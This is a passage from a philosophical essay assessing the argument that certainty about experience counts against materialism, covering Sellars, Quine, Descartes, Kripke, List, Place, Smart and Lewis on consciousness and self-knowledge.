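Carnap thus accepted something close to the second step of the starting-point argument. He wrote that all knowledge has its subjective origin in experience, but he did not think this counted against a language in which physics comes first. A critic of materialism could object that Carnap's standard for a definition was low. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required only that the old and new terms apply to the same things, not that they have the same sense. A physical definition of "pain" could pass this test without explaining why pain feels as it does. This objection is fair, but it relies on the explanatory gap, not on the fact that people know their experiences first.

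### The necktie shop

Carnap could not define individual colors until he had defined physical objects. His system defines green, for example, as the color of foliage. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, lectures given in London in 1956, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that people too learn the colors of things before they learn how things look to them.

Sellars attacked what he called the Myth of the Given. Something is given in this sense if a person knows it just by having an experience, without needing any other knowledge. Sellars accepted that people can simply see that a tie is green, but he held that they could do so only if they also knew other things.

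He first argued that believers in sense-data hold three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Anyone who senses something red thereby knows, without inference, that it is red.
2. Nobody has to learn how to sense red.
3. People do have to learn how to recognize that something is red, because this means applying a concept.

Someone who gives up the first claim, that sensing is a kind of knowledge, can still say that knowledge requires sensing, but sensing then cannot serve as a premise. Giving up the second, that the ability to sense is unlearned, makes sensing unlike feeling an itch, which nobody has to learn. Giving up the third, that the ability to know facts is learned, means crediting newborn babies with concepts, which most empiricists refuse to do. Sellars thought that philosophers had missed the problem because they confused sensations, which babies have, with knowledge that something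 is the case. Calling an itch true makes no more sense than calling it false, but someone who notices only that it can't be false may mistake sensations for an especially secure kind of knowledge.

He then imagined John, who works in a necktie shop and has only seen things in normal light. After electric lighting arrives, John offers a customer a tie that he calls green. The customer takes him outside, where John sees that the tie is blue, and points out that taking a tie outside does not change its color. At first John is confused. Back in the shop, he learns to say "it is blue", though he infers this rather than sees it. Later he learns to say "it looks green".

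According to Sellars, when John says that he *sees* that the tie is green, he is saying that his experience includes the claim "this is green", and he is endorsing that claim. When he says that the tie *looks* green, he attributes the same claim to his experience but does not endorse it. On this account, John has not noticed a new and safer fact about his own experience. Nobody could understand "looks green" without first understanding "is green", which requires knowing something about the conditions in which things look the color they are. A statement about how things look is safe because the speaker withholds endorsement of a claim about the physical world.

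This is a problem for the premise reading, since "it looks green to me" was supposed to be a premise that needed no knowledge of ties or lamps. A natural reply is that John may need ties and daylight to acquire the concept of looking green, and still be justified in applying it without relying on any belief about ties. Similarly, a student may need a teacher to learn what "prime" means, but a proof about primes does not depend on anything the teacher said. To answer this reply, Sellars must also claim that John's report counts as knowledge only if he knows something about the conditions in which he makes it, and many foundationalists deny this.

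Another reply is to give up words like "green". The direct phenomenal concepts that Chalmers describes contain the experience they are about, so they do not depend on a comparison with foliage or ties. Chalmers also avoids the problem of the three claims, because he distinguishes acquaintance with an experience from knowledge of it. But a belief of the form "this quality is R" is a poor premise for physics, because John could conclude nothing about a tie from it unless he also knew that R is the quality that green things cause in him under ordinary light. That second belief is not direct and can be false. The most certain beliefs about experience therefore contain too little information to support the rest of knowledge by themselves.

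### Jones's theory of inner episodes

Sellars still had to explain how people can report their own experiences without working them out from their behavior. He did so with a story he called a myth, about a community whose language covers only public objects and what people say and do. One member, Jones, notices that people behave intelligently even when they are silent. To explain this, he proposes that they have inner episodes similar to speech, which he calls thoughts. He later proposes impressions to explain why something can look red and triangular to a person when nothing red and triangular is there. Jones models impressions on little copies of the objects people see, but warns that they are states of the person and are not literally red or triangular.

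At this stage, people apply the theory to one another and to themselves by looking at behavior. Dick and his friend Tom can both conclude from Dick's behavior that he is thinking about lunch. Jones then trains Dick, applauding when he says "I am thinking that..." and his behavior supports this, and frowning when it does not. Eventually Dick can say what he is thinking without observing his own behavior. Jones teaches people to report their impressions in a similar way.

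The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* stresses that this story keeps much of the traditional picture. There are private inner episodes, and people can know about their own directly. Sellars also thought that the community discovered impressions rather than creating them by talking about them. The story therefore doesn't count against the claim that people have experiences. It shows that someone could know about their experiences directly using concepts that began as part of a theory. If human concepts of experience are at all like this, a person's reports could be immediate and sincere even if the theory behind them was partly wrong.

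Sellars did not offer the story of Jones as history. A phenomenal realist can object that the story suits thoughts better than pain. A child with a toothache seems to need no theory to notice that something is wrong, even if they need training to call it "pain" or to think of it as an inner state. Sellars was not arguing for materialism in its usual form, either. He believed that a theory that could explain the behavior of lifeless objects would not be enough to account for impressions, and that a full theory of sentient creatures would need variables that apply only to them.

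### Quine and the contents of science

In *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969), the American philosopher W. V. Quine gave a different argument against the idea of a foundation. He distinguished two tasks that empiricists had set themselves, one of which was to prove truths about the world from truths about sense experience. Quine thought Hume had already shown this to be hopeless, since even a modest generalization covers more cases than anyone has observed.

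The other was to translate statements about physical objects into statements about experience. Quine thought this failed because most such statements, taken alone, imply nothing about what people will experience. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a planet will appear at a certain place, and it does not. Her theory of gravity could be wrong, or her figure for the planet's mass, or her beliefs about the telescope. The observation shows that at least one of her assumptions is false, but not which one.

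Quine concluded that philosophers should give up both tasks and study how people actually get from sensory input to theories, which is a job for psychology. *Epistemology Naturalized* does not give a strong reason to go that far. Russell never claimed to prove that matter exists, and a foundationalist can require only that basic beliefs have some initial credibility. *Quine's Argument from Despair* grants this but finds a better argument in what Quine wrote before and after. In 1955 he wrote that "sense data are posits too", meaning that people assume them as part of a theory, much as they assume physical objects. One of his examples is the old idea that visual sense-data are flat. Philosophers believed they found this by introspection, but Quine thought they got it from the physical fact that the surface of the eye is two-dimensional. Painters have to be trained to put what they see onto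 a flat surface.

Quine considered the principle that all information about the world comes through the senses to be a scientific discovery, which new evidence could in theory overturn. This affects the starting-point argument, because someone who says "I learned all my physics through my senses" is relying on knowledge of eyes, ears and light. Nobody needs science to find out that the room disappears from view when they shut their eyes, but a person who reasons this way still takes for granted that they have eyes and that the room is still there.

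*Sensations and Phenomenology* finds the same dependence in Descartes. To show that there are sensations in the mind, Descartes started from swords, wounds and nerves, and observed that a movement in the body is nothing like the pain that follows it. He therefore relied on claims about bodies to conclude that sensations exist. According to the essay, people observe that they see and hear things, and only infer that colors and sounds are just sensations in the mind.

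Quine held that the theory of knowledge and natural science each contain the other. The theory of knowledge is part of science because the knower is a physical creature that receives light and sound and produces descriptions of the world. Science is also part of the theory of knowledge, because people built all of it, including psychology, from such input. Quine borrowed the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of scientists to a sailor who has to rebuild a boat while staying afloat in it. The starting-point argument includes Quine's claim that people built science from experience but omits his claim that science can study people and their experience.

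A defender of the argument can reasonably complain that Quine changed the subject. By "sensory evidence" he meant the stimulation of sense organs, and he was content to "let consciousness fall where it may". A zombie physicist would have the same evidence in this sense as a conscious one, since the same light would reach its eyes. But someone who has never heard of a retina can have good reasons to believe there is a table in the room, and these reasons do not seem to be facts about their retinas. The complaint shows that Quine did not prove that experience is irrelevant to evidence, but it does not show that evidence has to be felt. People learn physics by looking and listening, which involve both sensory information and experience, so how they learned it cannot settle which of the two gave them their reasons.

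### The lifeworld and the blind spot

Phenomenology, the study of experience as people live through it, also gives experience a basic role in science, but does not treat it as a set of premises. Its founder, Edmund Husserl, argued in *The Crisis of European Sciences*, written in the 1930s, that science grows out of the lifeworld, the everyday world of things, tools and other people that everyone takes for granted before doing any theory. One of his examples was Einstein's use of Albert Michelson's measurements of the speed of light. To rely on them, Einstein had to assume that Michelson was a competent person working with real equipment in a real room. Einstein knew about people and equipment from everyday life, and a physical description of Michelson's body could not have replaced that knowledge.

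The physicists Adam Frank and Marcelo Gleiser and the philosopher Evan Thompson developed this idea in *The Blind Spot* (2024). They illustrate it with the history of temperature. People began with bodily feelings of hot and cold, then made thermometers, agreed on fixed points such as the boiling of water, and eventually arrived at a theory in which temperature has no essential connection with feeling. Frank, Gleiser and Thompson accept the theory, but they think people make a mistake when they go on to treat the abstract quantity as the only real thing and forget the experience they needed to define and measure it. They do not conclude that science is arbitrary or that the world is a projection of the mind, so they differ from idealists, who hold that reality is fundamentally mental.

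This version avoids most of the objections of Sellars and Quine. Tables and other people are part of the lifeworld from the beginning, so it doesn't have to start from private sense-data and infer a table from them. But it also gives weaker support to the starting-point argument. Scientists also need eyes and language to do science, and they can still study both. Phenomenologists answer that experience is different, because people come across eyes and languages in experience but don't come across experience as one more thing. That may well be true of anyone's point of view while they are investigating something, but it doesn't follow that experience is made of anything different from what they investigate.

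### How much of the second step survives

A defender of the starting-point argument can keep the causal reading unchanged. The evidential reading also survives by the critics' own standards, since even Quine kept the principle that all evidence for science is sensory. McDowell (2019), in *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?*, points out that Sellars's stated target was traditional empiricism, the view that experience gives people knowledge that presupposes no other knowledge of the world. Someone can reject this view and still hold that people know things by experiencing them.

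A modest form of the premise reading is also still possible. A person's beliefs about how things seem may start out with some credibility, and may support a belief in physical objects because physical objects explain them best. Some philosophers go further. Wolfgang Schwarz, for example, proposes a Bayesian account of learning in which propositions that a person is certain of play a foundational role. But these views concern how to justify or revise beliefs. They do not show that people could compile a record of experience before knowing anything about the world, and then use it to overrule physics.

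The argument's third step, that no theory may overturn the datum it rests on, must also be weakened. Scientists can correct people's beliefs about their experience one at a time, as the virtual-reality experiments on color seem to have done. The worry about self-defeat arises only for a theory that implies that nobody has ever observed anything, and neither materialism nor strong illusionism implies this. Materialists and strong illusionists agree that the chemist saw the litmus paper turn red and had good reason to believe that the liquid was an acid. Strong illusionists deny only that seeing the paper had a phenomenal character, and chemists relied on no premise about phenomenal character when they worked out what litmus does.

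## From first in knowledge to first in reality

Suppose the first two steps of the starting-point argument hold in their modest forms, so that people are surer of their experience than of matter and need experience to find out about matter. It does not follow that experience is more basic than matter, or even that matter could not produce it. Aristotle explained why in *Posterior Analytics*, where he pointed out that "prior" and "better known" are ambiguous. Some things are prior for human beings, who come across them first because they are close to the senses. Other things are prior in the order of being, because they cause the rest, and these are usually far from the senses.

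Later in the same work, Aristotle gives the planets as an example. People can see that the planets do not twinkle, and since things that do not twinkle are near, they can infer that the planets are near. This inference proves that the planets are near but does not explain why, since their nearness is the reason they do not twinkle. What people learn first depends on what they learn second. Similarly, people knew that the moon is a sphere from the way it waxes, although it waxes that way because it is a sphere.

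A materialist can hold that experience comes first in knowledge but not in reality, like the steady light of the planets, which people notice first but which is a late effect of other things. In *Consciousness is not fundamental*, the neuroscientist James Cooke uses this distinction against idealists. He compares their reasoning to concluding that a territory is made of paper because every map of it is on paper. The comparison shows that the inference is bad, but it does not establish that consciousness is not fundamental, because something people know first could also be basic. The order in which people learn things is poor evidence either way, so moving from certainty about experience to a conclusion about what experience is requires a further argument.

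### Descartes and the right-angled triangle

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism and Mind* sets out an argument for dualism that Descartes appears to draw from the cogito. He is certain that he exists but not that his body does, so he is not his body. He must be a thinking thing of some other kind.

In 1640, the theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that Descartes's argument showed only that a person can know something about themselves without knowing anything about their body. His comments appear with the replies in Descartes's *Objections III and IV, and Replies*. Arnauld imagined a man who knows clearly and with certainty that a triangle inside a semicircle, with the diameter as its longest side, has a right angle. But the man doubts that the square on the longest side equals the sum of the squares on the other two, because he has never learned Pythagoras's theorem or a bad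 argument has misled him about it. If he reasoned as Descartes did, he would wrongly conclude that this equality is no part of the triangle's nature and that God could make a right-angled triangle without it. Similarly, Arnauld wrote, someone who knows clearly that they think might be wrong to suppose that they are nothing more than a thinking thing.

Descartes replied that he had not meant to prove the distinction from doubt alone. He had waited until his Sixth Meditation, where he argued that God can create separately any two things that a person clearly and distinctly understands separately. He also gave three reasons why the mind is not like the triangle:

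1. Mind and body are each complete things that could exist alone, but an equality between squares is not a thing at all.
2. Nobody can clearly understand why the equality holds without seeing that the triangle has a right angle, whereas people can understand the mind without the body and the body without the mind.
3. A person may fail to think of the equality, but cannot clearly understand a right-angled triangle as lacking it. A person can clearly understand the mind while denying that it has any property of a body.

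The first reply assumes what Arnauld was questioning. If thinking is something that certain bodies do, a mind can no more exist on its own than a walk can. The third reply is much better, and the zombie argument is a modern version of it, since both start from what a person can coherently conceive. But the third reply requires a way to tell a clear understanding from a failure to notice a contradiction. The man in Arnauld's example noticed no contradiction when he denied the theorem. Descartes granted that there might be much in himself that he was not yet aware of, but insisted that he could exist with only what he was aware of. Arnauld had asked how Descartes could know this, and being certain that one is thinking does not answer that question.

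### The masked man

Philosophers call the mistake in the simple argument from doubt the masked-man fallacy. The name comes from an example in which someone knows who their father is, does not know who the masked man is, and concludes that the masked man is not their father.

Suppose that Ben hears someone practicing the violin in the apartment above his every evening. He reasons:

1. I am certain that the violinist lives above me.
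2. I am not certain that my dentist lives above me.
3. So the violinist is not my dentist.

Both premises are true, but Ben's dentist is the violinist. She moved in last month. Ben was relying on Leibniz's law, which says that if two things are really one thing, whatever is true of the first is true of the second. The law is correct, but Ben misapplied it, because whether he is certain that this woman lives above him depends on whether he thinks of her as the violinist or as his dentist. He needed a fact that does not depend on how he thinks of a person, such as where that person is. If his wife calls to say that the violinist is playing upstairs while the dentist is treating him across town, he can safely conclude that they are different people.

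People make the same mistake when they argue that their pain is not the firing of neurons because they are certain of their pain but not certain that any neurons are firing. A person could be certain of a brain state when thinking of it as pain and know nothing about it as a brain state. This does not show that pain is a brain state. It shows that the argument fails whether or not pain is one, just as Ben's argument would have failed even if his dentist had lived in another city.

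A dualist may answer that Ben knows the violinist only by her playing, whereas a person in pain has the pain itself. Saul Kripke built an argument against materialism on the point that whatever feels like pain is pain. But the dualist's answer requires more than people's certainty that they are in pain. They must also know the nature of their pain so fully, just by feeling it, that they would notice if it were physical. This is the thesis of revelation, and someone can be completely certain of being in pain without accepting it.

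### When a theory corrects its own evidence

The third, more modest step of the starting-point argument is that no theory may overturn the datum it rests on, whether or not that datum is basic. The worry is at least as old as Democritus, the Greek philosopher who held that only atoms and empty space are real and that sweetness, bitterness and color exist by convention. In a fragment preserved by the physician Galen, Democritus has the senses rebuke the intellect for taking its evidence from them and then trying to overthrow them, and warn that if they fall, the intellect will fall too.

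Democritus was describing a difficulty for his own theory, but he did not abandon it. Aristotle's student Theophrastus reports that Democritus explained tastes by the shapes of atoms and attributed sourness to atoms with many angles. If this were right, a sour taste would still be good evidence about the food. The taster would be wrong only to suppose that the atoms themselves were sour.

Bertrand Russell gave the problem a sharper form in *An Inquiry into Meaning and Truth* (1940). Naive realism is the view that things are just as they appear, so that grass is green, stones are hard and snow is cold in exactly the way people experience them. Physicists begin as naive realists about their instruments. But physics teaches that the green, hardness and cold that people know from experience are not in the grass, the stones or the snow. With N for naive realism and P for physics, Russell's argument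 runs:

- If N is true, P is true.
- If P is true, N is false.
- So if N is true, N is false.
- So N is false.

The argument refutes naive realism but not physics. Its first premise is open to question, because trusting one's eyes provides evidence for physics but does not guarantee that it is true. The bigger problem is that if physicists arrived at physics through a false belief, it is unclear what now supports it. Russell's own description of observation suggests an answer. If physics is right, he wrote, someone who seems to be observing a stone is really observing the stone's effects on themselves. Those effects vary with the stone, so they can still be evidence about it. The physicist has replaced the original belief with a weaker one that still supports physics.

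Ordinary measurement involves smaller corrections of the same kind. An engineer can use steel rulers to discover that steel expands when warm. This implies that some of her readings were slightly off, because the rulers expanded too. She corrects them, and the corrected readings still support the discovery.

A theory can therefore imply that the observations behind it were partly wrong, as long as a corrected version of them still supports it. If no corrected version does, the theory is self-defeating. Some cosmological models imply that most observers with humanlike memories are brains that formed by chance out of random motions of matter, and that their memories of telescopes and laboratories are false. Anyone who believed such a model would have reason to distrust the data that led to it, and the physicist Sean Carroll argues that this is a good reason not to believe it. The model could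 still be true, because self-defeat removes a person's grounds for believing a theory without showing that the theory is false.

Materialism does not have this problem. On a materialist account, the experience of reading a dial is a brain process caused by light from the dial, and it changes when the dial does. A materialist can accept every reading and also explain why readings are reliable. A materialist may also tell people that they are wrong about the nature of their experience, but this doesn't weaken the evidence for physics, just as it didn't weaken the chemist's reasons for calling the liquid an acid.

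### Schopenhauer's forgotten subject

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought materialists made a mistake before they considered any evidence. In *The World as Will and Representation*, he called materialism "the philosophy of the subject who forgets to take account of himself". A materialist begins with matter and proceeds through chemistry, plants and animals to creatures that know things. Schopenhauer thought the materialist should then burst out laughing, realizing that knowledge had been there from the beginning, because the matter in the first step was already matter as some knower thinks of it. He compared the materialist to Baron Münchhausen, who claimed to have lifted himself and his horse out of the water by pulling on his own hair.

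This is a fair complaint about any materialist who never explains how a physical creature could come to know anything. As an argument against materialism, however, it also needs the premise, which Schopenhauer accepted, that objects can exist only for a subject. The fact that nobody can think about matter without thinking does not show that matter needs a thinker. In a comment on Cooke's article, a reader named Brandon Williams similarly objected that materialists use concepts and inferences, which exist only in consciousness, to argue for a world outside it. But using concepts to describe a world does not make that world depend on them, just as a historian can write in English about the centuries before anyone spoke it.

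### Whether idealism is more economical

Idealists can grant all this and argue from simplicity instead. They say that everyone has to accept that experience exists, so a theory that adds matter adds something unnecessary. Idealism is a minority view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003), 7% of philosophers in the 2020 survey accepted or leaned toward it when asked about the external world, and it was not an option in the question about consciousness.

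Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) make a recent version of the argument in *Position*, a paper on whether it is permissible to unplug a machine that seems conscious. They start with the philosopher Bernardo Kastrup's analytic idealism, which takes consciousness as "the only undeniable datum" and therefore as the fundamental reality. On this view, the physical world is how mental processes appear from outside, and a person's brain is what their mind looks like to others. The hard problem then disappears, because nobody has to explain how mindless matter gives rise to experience. Since observations fit both idealism and physicalism, Bekkers and Ciaunica think people should choose between them by their coherence and simplicity.

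In their own version, biological idealism, reality is like an ocean, which they call the field of existence. Lifeless objects are ripples in it, while living things are whirlpools, which keep themselves going. Only living things are conscious subjects.

Economy does not favor idealism as clearly as this suggests. Bekkers and Ciaunica themselves rate physicalism as equally economical in a comparison of the main theories, because both views start with one basic kind of thing. Idealism's advantage is that it avoids the hard problem, but each kind of idealism takes on a different problem to do so. By their account, Kastrup's has to explain how one universal consciousness splits into separate minds, and their own has to explain how self-sustaining individuals form in the field.

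The field also differs from what people find undeniable. Bekkers and Ciaunica distinguish felt experience from a deeper kind, the process of living through something, which they treat as fundamental. This deeper kind continues in dreamless sleep and under anesthesia, so a patient whose toe is amputated during surgery undergoes the loss without feeling it. But when people say they can't doubt their experience, they mean the felt kind, and nobody is certain in that way of what they undergo while unconscious.

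Bekkers and Ciaunica reason that a person's existence is experiential and that the person is part of the field, so the field must be experiential too. This does not follow. In their own comparison, a whirlpool is part of the ocean and spins, but the ocean as a whole does not spin.

The existence of other people is a further problem for the appeal to economy. Someone who accepted only what they could not doubt would be left with their own present experience, and the simplest theory of that experience is solipsism, the view that no other minds exist. Bekkers and Ciaunica reject solipsism and hold that other people are other whirlpools, and that a living body is what such a whirlpool looks like from outside. This is sensible, but they can support it only by an inference from how other bodies look and behave, and a materialist has to rely on the same inference.

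The idealist must also explain why different people find the same world. Two people who stub their toes on the same table in the dark each feel a pain that neither invented. Bekkers and Ciaunica say that the field exists independently of any individual and that physics correctly describes how it behaves. That answers the question, but the field then has every role that matter was supposed to have. The remaining disagreement is about what the field is like in itself. On this point their view comes close to Russellian monism, which holds that physics describes the structure of things and that experience belongs to their inner nature.

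Idealists have particular trouble with the time before there were any minds. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and for a long while nothing lived on it. George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century idealist, could say that God perceived it. Schopenhauer wrote that the existence of the whole world depends on the first eye that opened, even if it belonged to an insect, and he admitted that this eye could have developed only through a long series of earlier causes. He answered that time itself is part of how subjects represent the world, so the ages before the first eye exist only as the past of a represented world. This is consistent, but it turns geology into a description of something that had no existence of its own, and few people would accept that to save a basic posit. Bekkers and Ciaunica do not have to go so far, because their field can be older than life. But on their account the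 field then existed for a very long time without any conscious subject, and it is hard to see what made it mental rather than physical.

### Facts about who one is

List (2023), in *The first-personal argument against physicalism*, does not rely on what people know first or most surely. His claim is that a complete physical description would leave some facts out. The argument concerns indexical facts, the ones people state with words like "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who is speaking, where and when. It has three premises:

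1. Some facts about experience are first-personal and indexical.
2. Physical facts, as people ordinarily understand them, are third-personal and not indexical.
3. Third-personal facts do not fix first-personal ones.

If all three premises are true, the physical facts do not determine all the facts about experience, and materialism is false. List supports the third premise with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. One god lives on mountain A and another on mountain B. Both know every fact about the world that can be stated without indexical words, but neither knows which god he is.

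List also puts the point formally, treating an ordinary fact as the set of possible worlds in which it holds and a first-personal fact as a set of pairs (w, c), where w is a world and c is a subject in it. The two gods, a and b, live in the same world w, so every ordinary fact is the same for both. But "I live on mountain A" is true at (w, a) and false at (w, b), so the ordinary facts about w do not determine whether it is true.

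Critics reply that this argument repeats the masked man fallacy. When List thinks "I am seeing a tomato" and a friend thinks "Christian is seeing a tomato", the same fact makes both thoughts true, because "I" and "Christian" are two ways of presenting the same man. The pairs would then represent ways of thinking about the world, not extra facts in it. List answers that this view leaves out the world as he finds it, in which one person's experiences are his and everyone else's are not. He cites Chalmers, who allowed that indexical facts may be basic but called them thin compared with facts about consciousness.

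Chalmers's remark points to a weakness in the argument. A passenger with a complete railroad timetable may still not know what time it is now. A robot with a complete map of a warehouse full of identical robots might have no record of which one it was, even if no robot had ever felt anything. Facts about who one is or what time it is can therefore be missing even where no experience is involved. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, whose early work List draws on, included even everyone's sensations in his complete impersonal description of the world, and thought it omitted only which of those people he was.

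The example of the gods supports the third premise for facts about who someone is. It does not show that the physical facts leave open whether anyone is in pain, or what the pain feels like. List would resist separating these two kinds of fact, because in his view to be conscious is for some first-personal facts to hold from one's own perspective. But someone who doubts that view will want a separate reason to think that the physical facts leave out how pain feels, and the available reasons are the familiar arguments about Mary and zombies.

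List accepts that his argument also counts against standard dualism. Even if Chalmers adds nonphysical properties to the inventory of the world, no one can learn from that inventory which person they are. Someone who wants to support dualism with the starting-point argument should therefore not rely on List's argument.

His argument also has a price, which DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, work out by building on List's *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness* (2023). Suppose Christian is looking at a beige computer screen and you are not. From where he stands it is a fact that "I am seeing a beige screen", and from where you stand it is a fact that "I am not seeing a beige screen". If both are facts in their own right, and not merely relative to someone, they cannot belong to one coherent world. DeBrota and List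 see four ways out for anyone who believes in first-personal facts:

- Only one conscious subject exists.
- First-personal facts hold only relative to a subject, although DeBrota and List doubt that they would then still be first-personal.
- Reality as a whole is incoherent and contains coherent fragments.
- Each subject has a world of their own, and no single world contains everything.

DeBrota and List argue that the last three deserve serious attention, partly because quantum mechanics raises similar doubts about the idea of one objective world. They also acknowledge that most theorists would rather deny that there are first-personal facts. Denying them seems the better choice, as long as materialists can explain why the "I" seems to add something.

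In *A response to Mary* (2025), the philosopher Jenann Ismael and the physicist Carlo Rovelli offer part of such an explanation. They are answering Jackson's argument, but what they say about first-person knowledge also applies here. If materialism is true, knowing something is itself a physical state of the knower, so knowing all about a state is a different condition from being in it. They describe a room of small robots, each of which records where every robot is and whether that robot's light is on. A robot's light comes on when it reaches a certain red spot, and stays on. A robot can have a complete record of the room whether or not it has been to the spot, but going there changes its physical state. If "knowing what it is like" to be on the spot means having been there, the robot gains this knowledge without learning about anything nonphysical. What "I" and "this state" refer to depends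 on which system uses them, so a materialist should expect some knowledge to be available only to the system it concerns.

The robots do not show that seeing red is like having a light switched on. Ismael and Rovelli concede that their argument will not persuade anyone who insists that knowing what something is like is more than being in a physical state, but they reply that such a person is assuming that materialism is false. They acknowledge that their own account assumes materialism, because they set out only to show that Mary's discovery is compatible with it.

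Other materialists accept that an objective description must be incomplete. Robert Howell's *Ontology of Subjective Physicalism* (2019) argues that Jackson should have concluded that objective theories cannot fully describe the world, not that physicalism is false. Tim Crane similarly distinguishes between facts people can learn from books and facts they can learn only by having a certain experience or being in a certain position. According to List, accepting that objective descriptions are incomplete concedes a core part of the case against physicalism as usually understood. It does concede that no textbook could teach Mary everything. But Howell still holds that the physical facts necessitate the facts about experience, and materialism, as a claim about what exists, requires no more than that.

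## Materialism that accepts experience

A materialist can say that pain is real, that people in pain are certain of it, and that it is a process in the brain. Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, calls this the standard view among materialists. On this view consciousness exists, but people tend to have false beliefs about it, such as that it is not physical. Materialists who hold this view therefore reject the fifth step of the starting-point argument, that materialism denies experience or leaves it out. But they have to explain how pain could be a brain process when it seems so unlike one.

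### Clouds, lightning and a green after-image

In the 1950s many philosophers thought that logic alone ruled out this view. People can describe their sensations without knowing that they have brains, and it is not contradictory to say that someone is in pain while nothing is happening in their brain. Place accepted both points in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956) but denied that they settled the question. He distinguished two uses of "is". A square is an equilateral rectangle by definition, but "his table is an old packing case" just happens to be true, and someone has to look at the table to find out. Place meant "consciousness is a brain process" in the second way, as a scientific hypothesis.

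Anyone can look at a particular table and see that it is a packing case, but nobody who attends to a sensation will see nerve impulses. Place compared this to lightning, in which people never see electric charges, however closely they look at the flash. Scientists still conclude that lightning is a movement of charges, because that movement explains why observers see a flash. A correlation alone would not be enough. The tides correlate with the phases of the moon, but a record of the tides is not a record of the moon. To show that consciousness is a brain process, scientists would therefore have to use brain processes to explain what people report when they introspect.

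Place thought this task looked harder than it was because of a mistake he called the phenomenological fallacy, which is to treat a description of how things look as a description of objects on a kind of internal cinema screen. For example, someone who has been staring at a bright red light may see a green after-image, though nothing in the room or in their brain is green. Place held that this person is reporting the sort of experience they normally have when they look at a patch of green light, not describing a green object inside themselves, which physics would have no place for. Like Sellars, whose lectures date from the same year, he thought people learn to describe things before they learn to describe their experience of them.

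This removes the green object but keeps the experience, as Place intended. He thought sensations and mental images were inner processes that behaviorists had failed to account for. However, his test for the identity requires only that brain processes explain people's reports, and anyone who accepts the hard problem will say the experience needs explaining too.

### Smart's topic-neutral reports

J. J. C. Smart had discussed the idea with Place in Adelaide, and he defended it in *Sensations and Brain Processes* in 1959. Science seemed to be showing that everything in the world except consciousness was an arrangement of physical parts. Smart resisted making that exception by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should not assume more kinds of thing than necessary.

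Smart also had to answer an objection he credited to the philosopher Max Black. Suppose that a person's experience of a yellowish-orange after-image is the same event as a certain process in their brain. The person still picks out this event by some feature, such as how it looks to them, and that feature might be nonphysical even if the event is not.

Smart replied that "I see a yellowish-orange after-image" means roughly that something is going on in the speaker that is like what goes on when the speaker is awake, with open eyes and a well-lit orange in front of them. This analysis is topic-neutral, because it leaves open whether the "something" is in a brain or in a soul. The speaker reports a likeness without saying what it consists in. Smart thought people often notice that two things are alike before they can say how, and that brain science could explain the likeness in this case.

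The analysis avoids nonphysical features, but it omits what the experience is like. Two people whose color experiences were swapped could both make the report truthfully, and so could a zombie. Byrne describes in *Do Phenomenal Concepts Misrepresent* how critics used such cases to argue that people do not think about their sensations only in terms of the circumstances in which they occur. Since the 1990s physicalists have mostly conceded that people also have phenomenal concepts, which capture what it is like to have an experience, but this concession exposes them to a more difficult objection.

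### Kripke on heat and pain

Place thought his hypothesis, if true, merely happened to be true. In his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued that identities of this kind cannot just happen to be true. For example, if heat is the motion of molecules, heat could not exist without moving molecules.

It may still seem that heat could have been something else, such as a fluid. Kripke explained this impression by saying that people are really imagining a world in which a fluid makes them feel warm. That fluid would not be heat, because heat is distinct from the feeling it causes.

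This explanation does not work for pain. It also seems that there could have been pain without any C-fibers firing. To explain this as a mistake of the same kind, a materialist would have to say that people are imagining something that feels like pain but isn't pain. But anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. If pain is the firing of C-fibers, there could not have been pain without it.
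2. It seems that there could have been.
3. Either this impression is correct, or people are confusing pain with something that only feels like pain.
4. Nothing only feels like pain.
5. So the impression is correct, and pain is not the firing of C-fibers.

Materialists who accept experience usually grant the fourth step. The third is weaker, because someone can be wrong about what is possible without mistaking one thing for another. The man in Arnauld's example thought Pythagoras's theorem could be false of a right-angled triangle. He was wrong because he did not know something about the triangle's nature, not because he had confused it with a look-alike.

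A defender of Kripke can reply that the man could have corrected his mistake by reasoning, whereas no amount of reasoning seems to lead from C-fibers to pain. That is true, but it only restates the explanatory gap and doesn't show that pain has no hidden nature. The third step therefore depends on revelation, the premise that people who feel pain thereby know everything about what pain is. If that were so, there would be nothing for them to miss, and the step would be secure.

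### Revelation

Bertrand Russell came close to this thesis in 1912, when he wrote that he knew a color "perfectly and completely" when he saw it. The argument from revelation to the falsity of materialism is short:

1. Someone who attends to a pain can know, from that alone, everything that is essential to pain.
2. If materialism is true, it is essential to pain that it is a certain physical process, or a process with a certain function.
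3. So if materialism is true, someone who attends to a pain can know from that alone which physical process or function it is.
4. Nobody can know this just by attending to a pain.
5. So materialism is false.

The argument is valid and nobody doubts its fourth step, so David Lewis rejected the first in *Should a Materialist Believe in Qualia?* (1995). Philosophers call the felt qualities of experiences "qualia". Lewis thought that, according to the everyday concept of qualia, people who have an experience know exactly what its quality is, in an unusually demanding sense that includes knowing its essence. If qualia are physical properties, people hardly ever know them in this sense, since otherwise discoveries in neurophysiology would be easy to make. Lewis still accepted that qualia exist, because he thought some physical properties fitted the everyday concept well enough to deserve the name,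 though none fitted it perfectly.

Lewis used materialism to argue that revelation is false, so his argument gives a dualist no reason to reject revelation. But there are other reasons to doubt it. Someone with no musical training may hear a chord as one rich sound. After some practice they can pick out three notes, and they may say they heard all three from the start. If they are right, their earlier experience had parts they did not know about. The training may have changed the experience, though, so the example is not decisive.

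David Armstrong suggested a reason people might believe in revelation even if it is false. In an old stage trick, a woman with a black cloth over her head stands in front of a black background. The audience does not see her head and mistakenly thinks it sees that she has no head. On Armstrong's account, people likewise do not perceive through introspection that their experiences are physical, and they mistakenly think they perceive that their experiences are not physical. Chalmers lists this "headless woman illusion" among materialists' attempts to explain why people think the mind is nonphysical.

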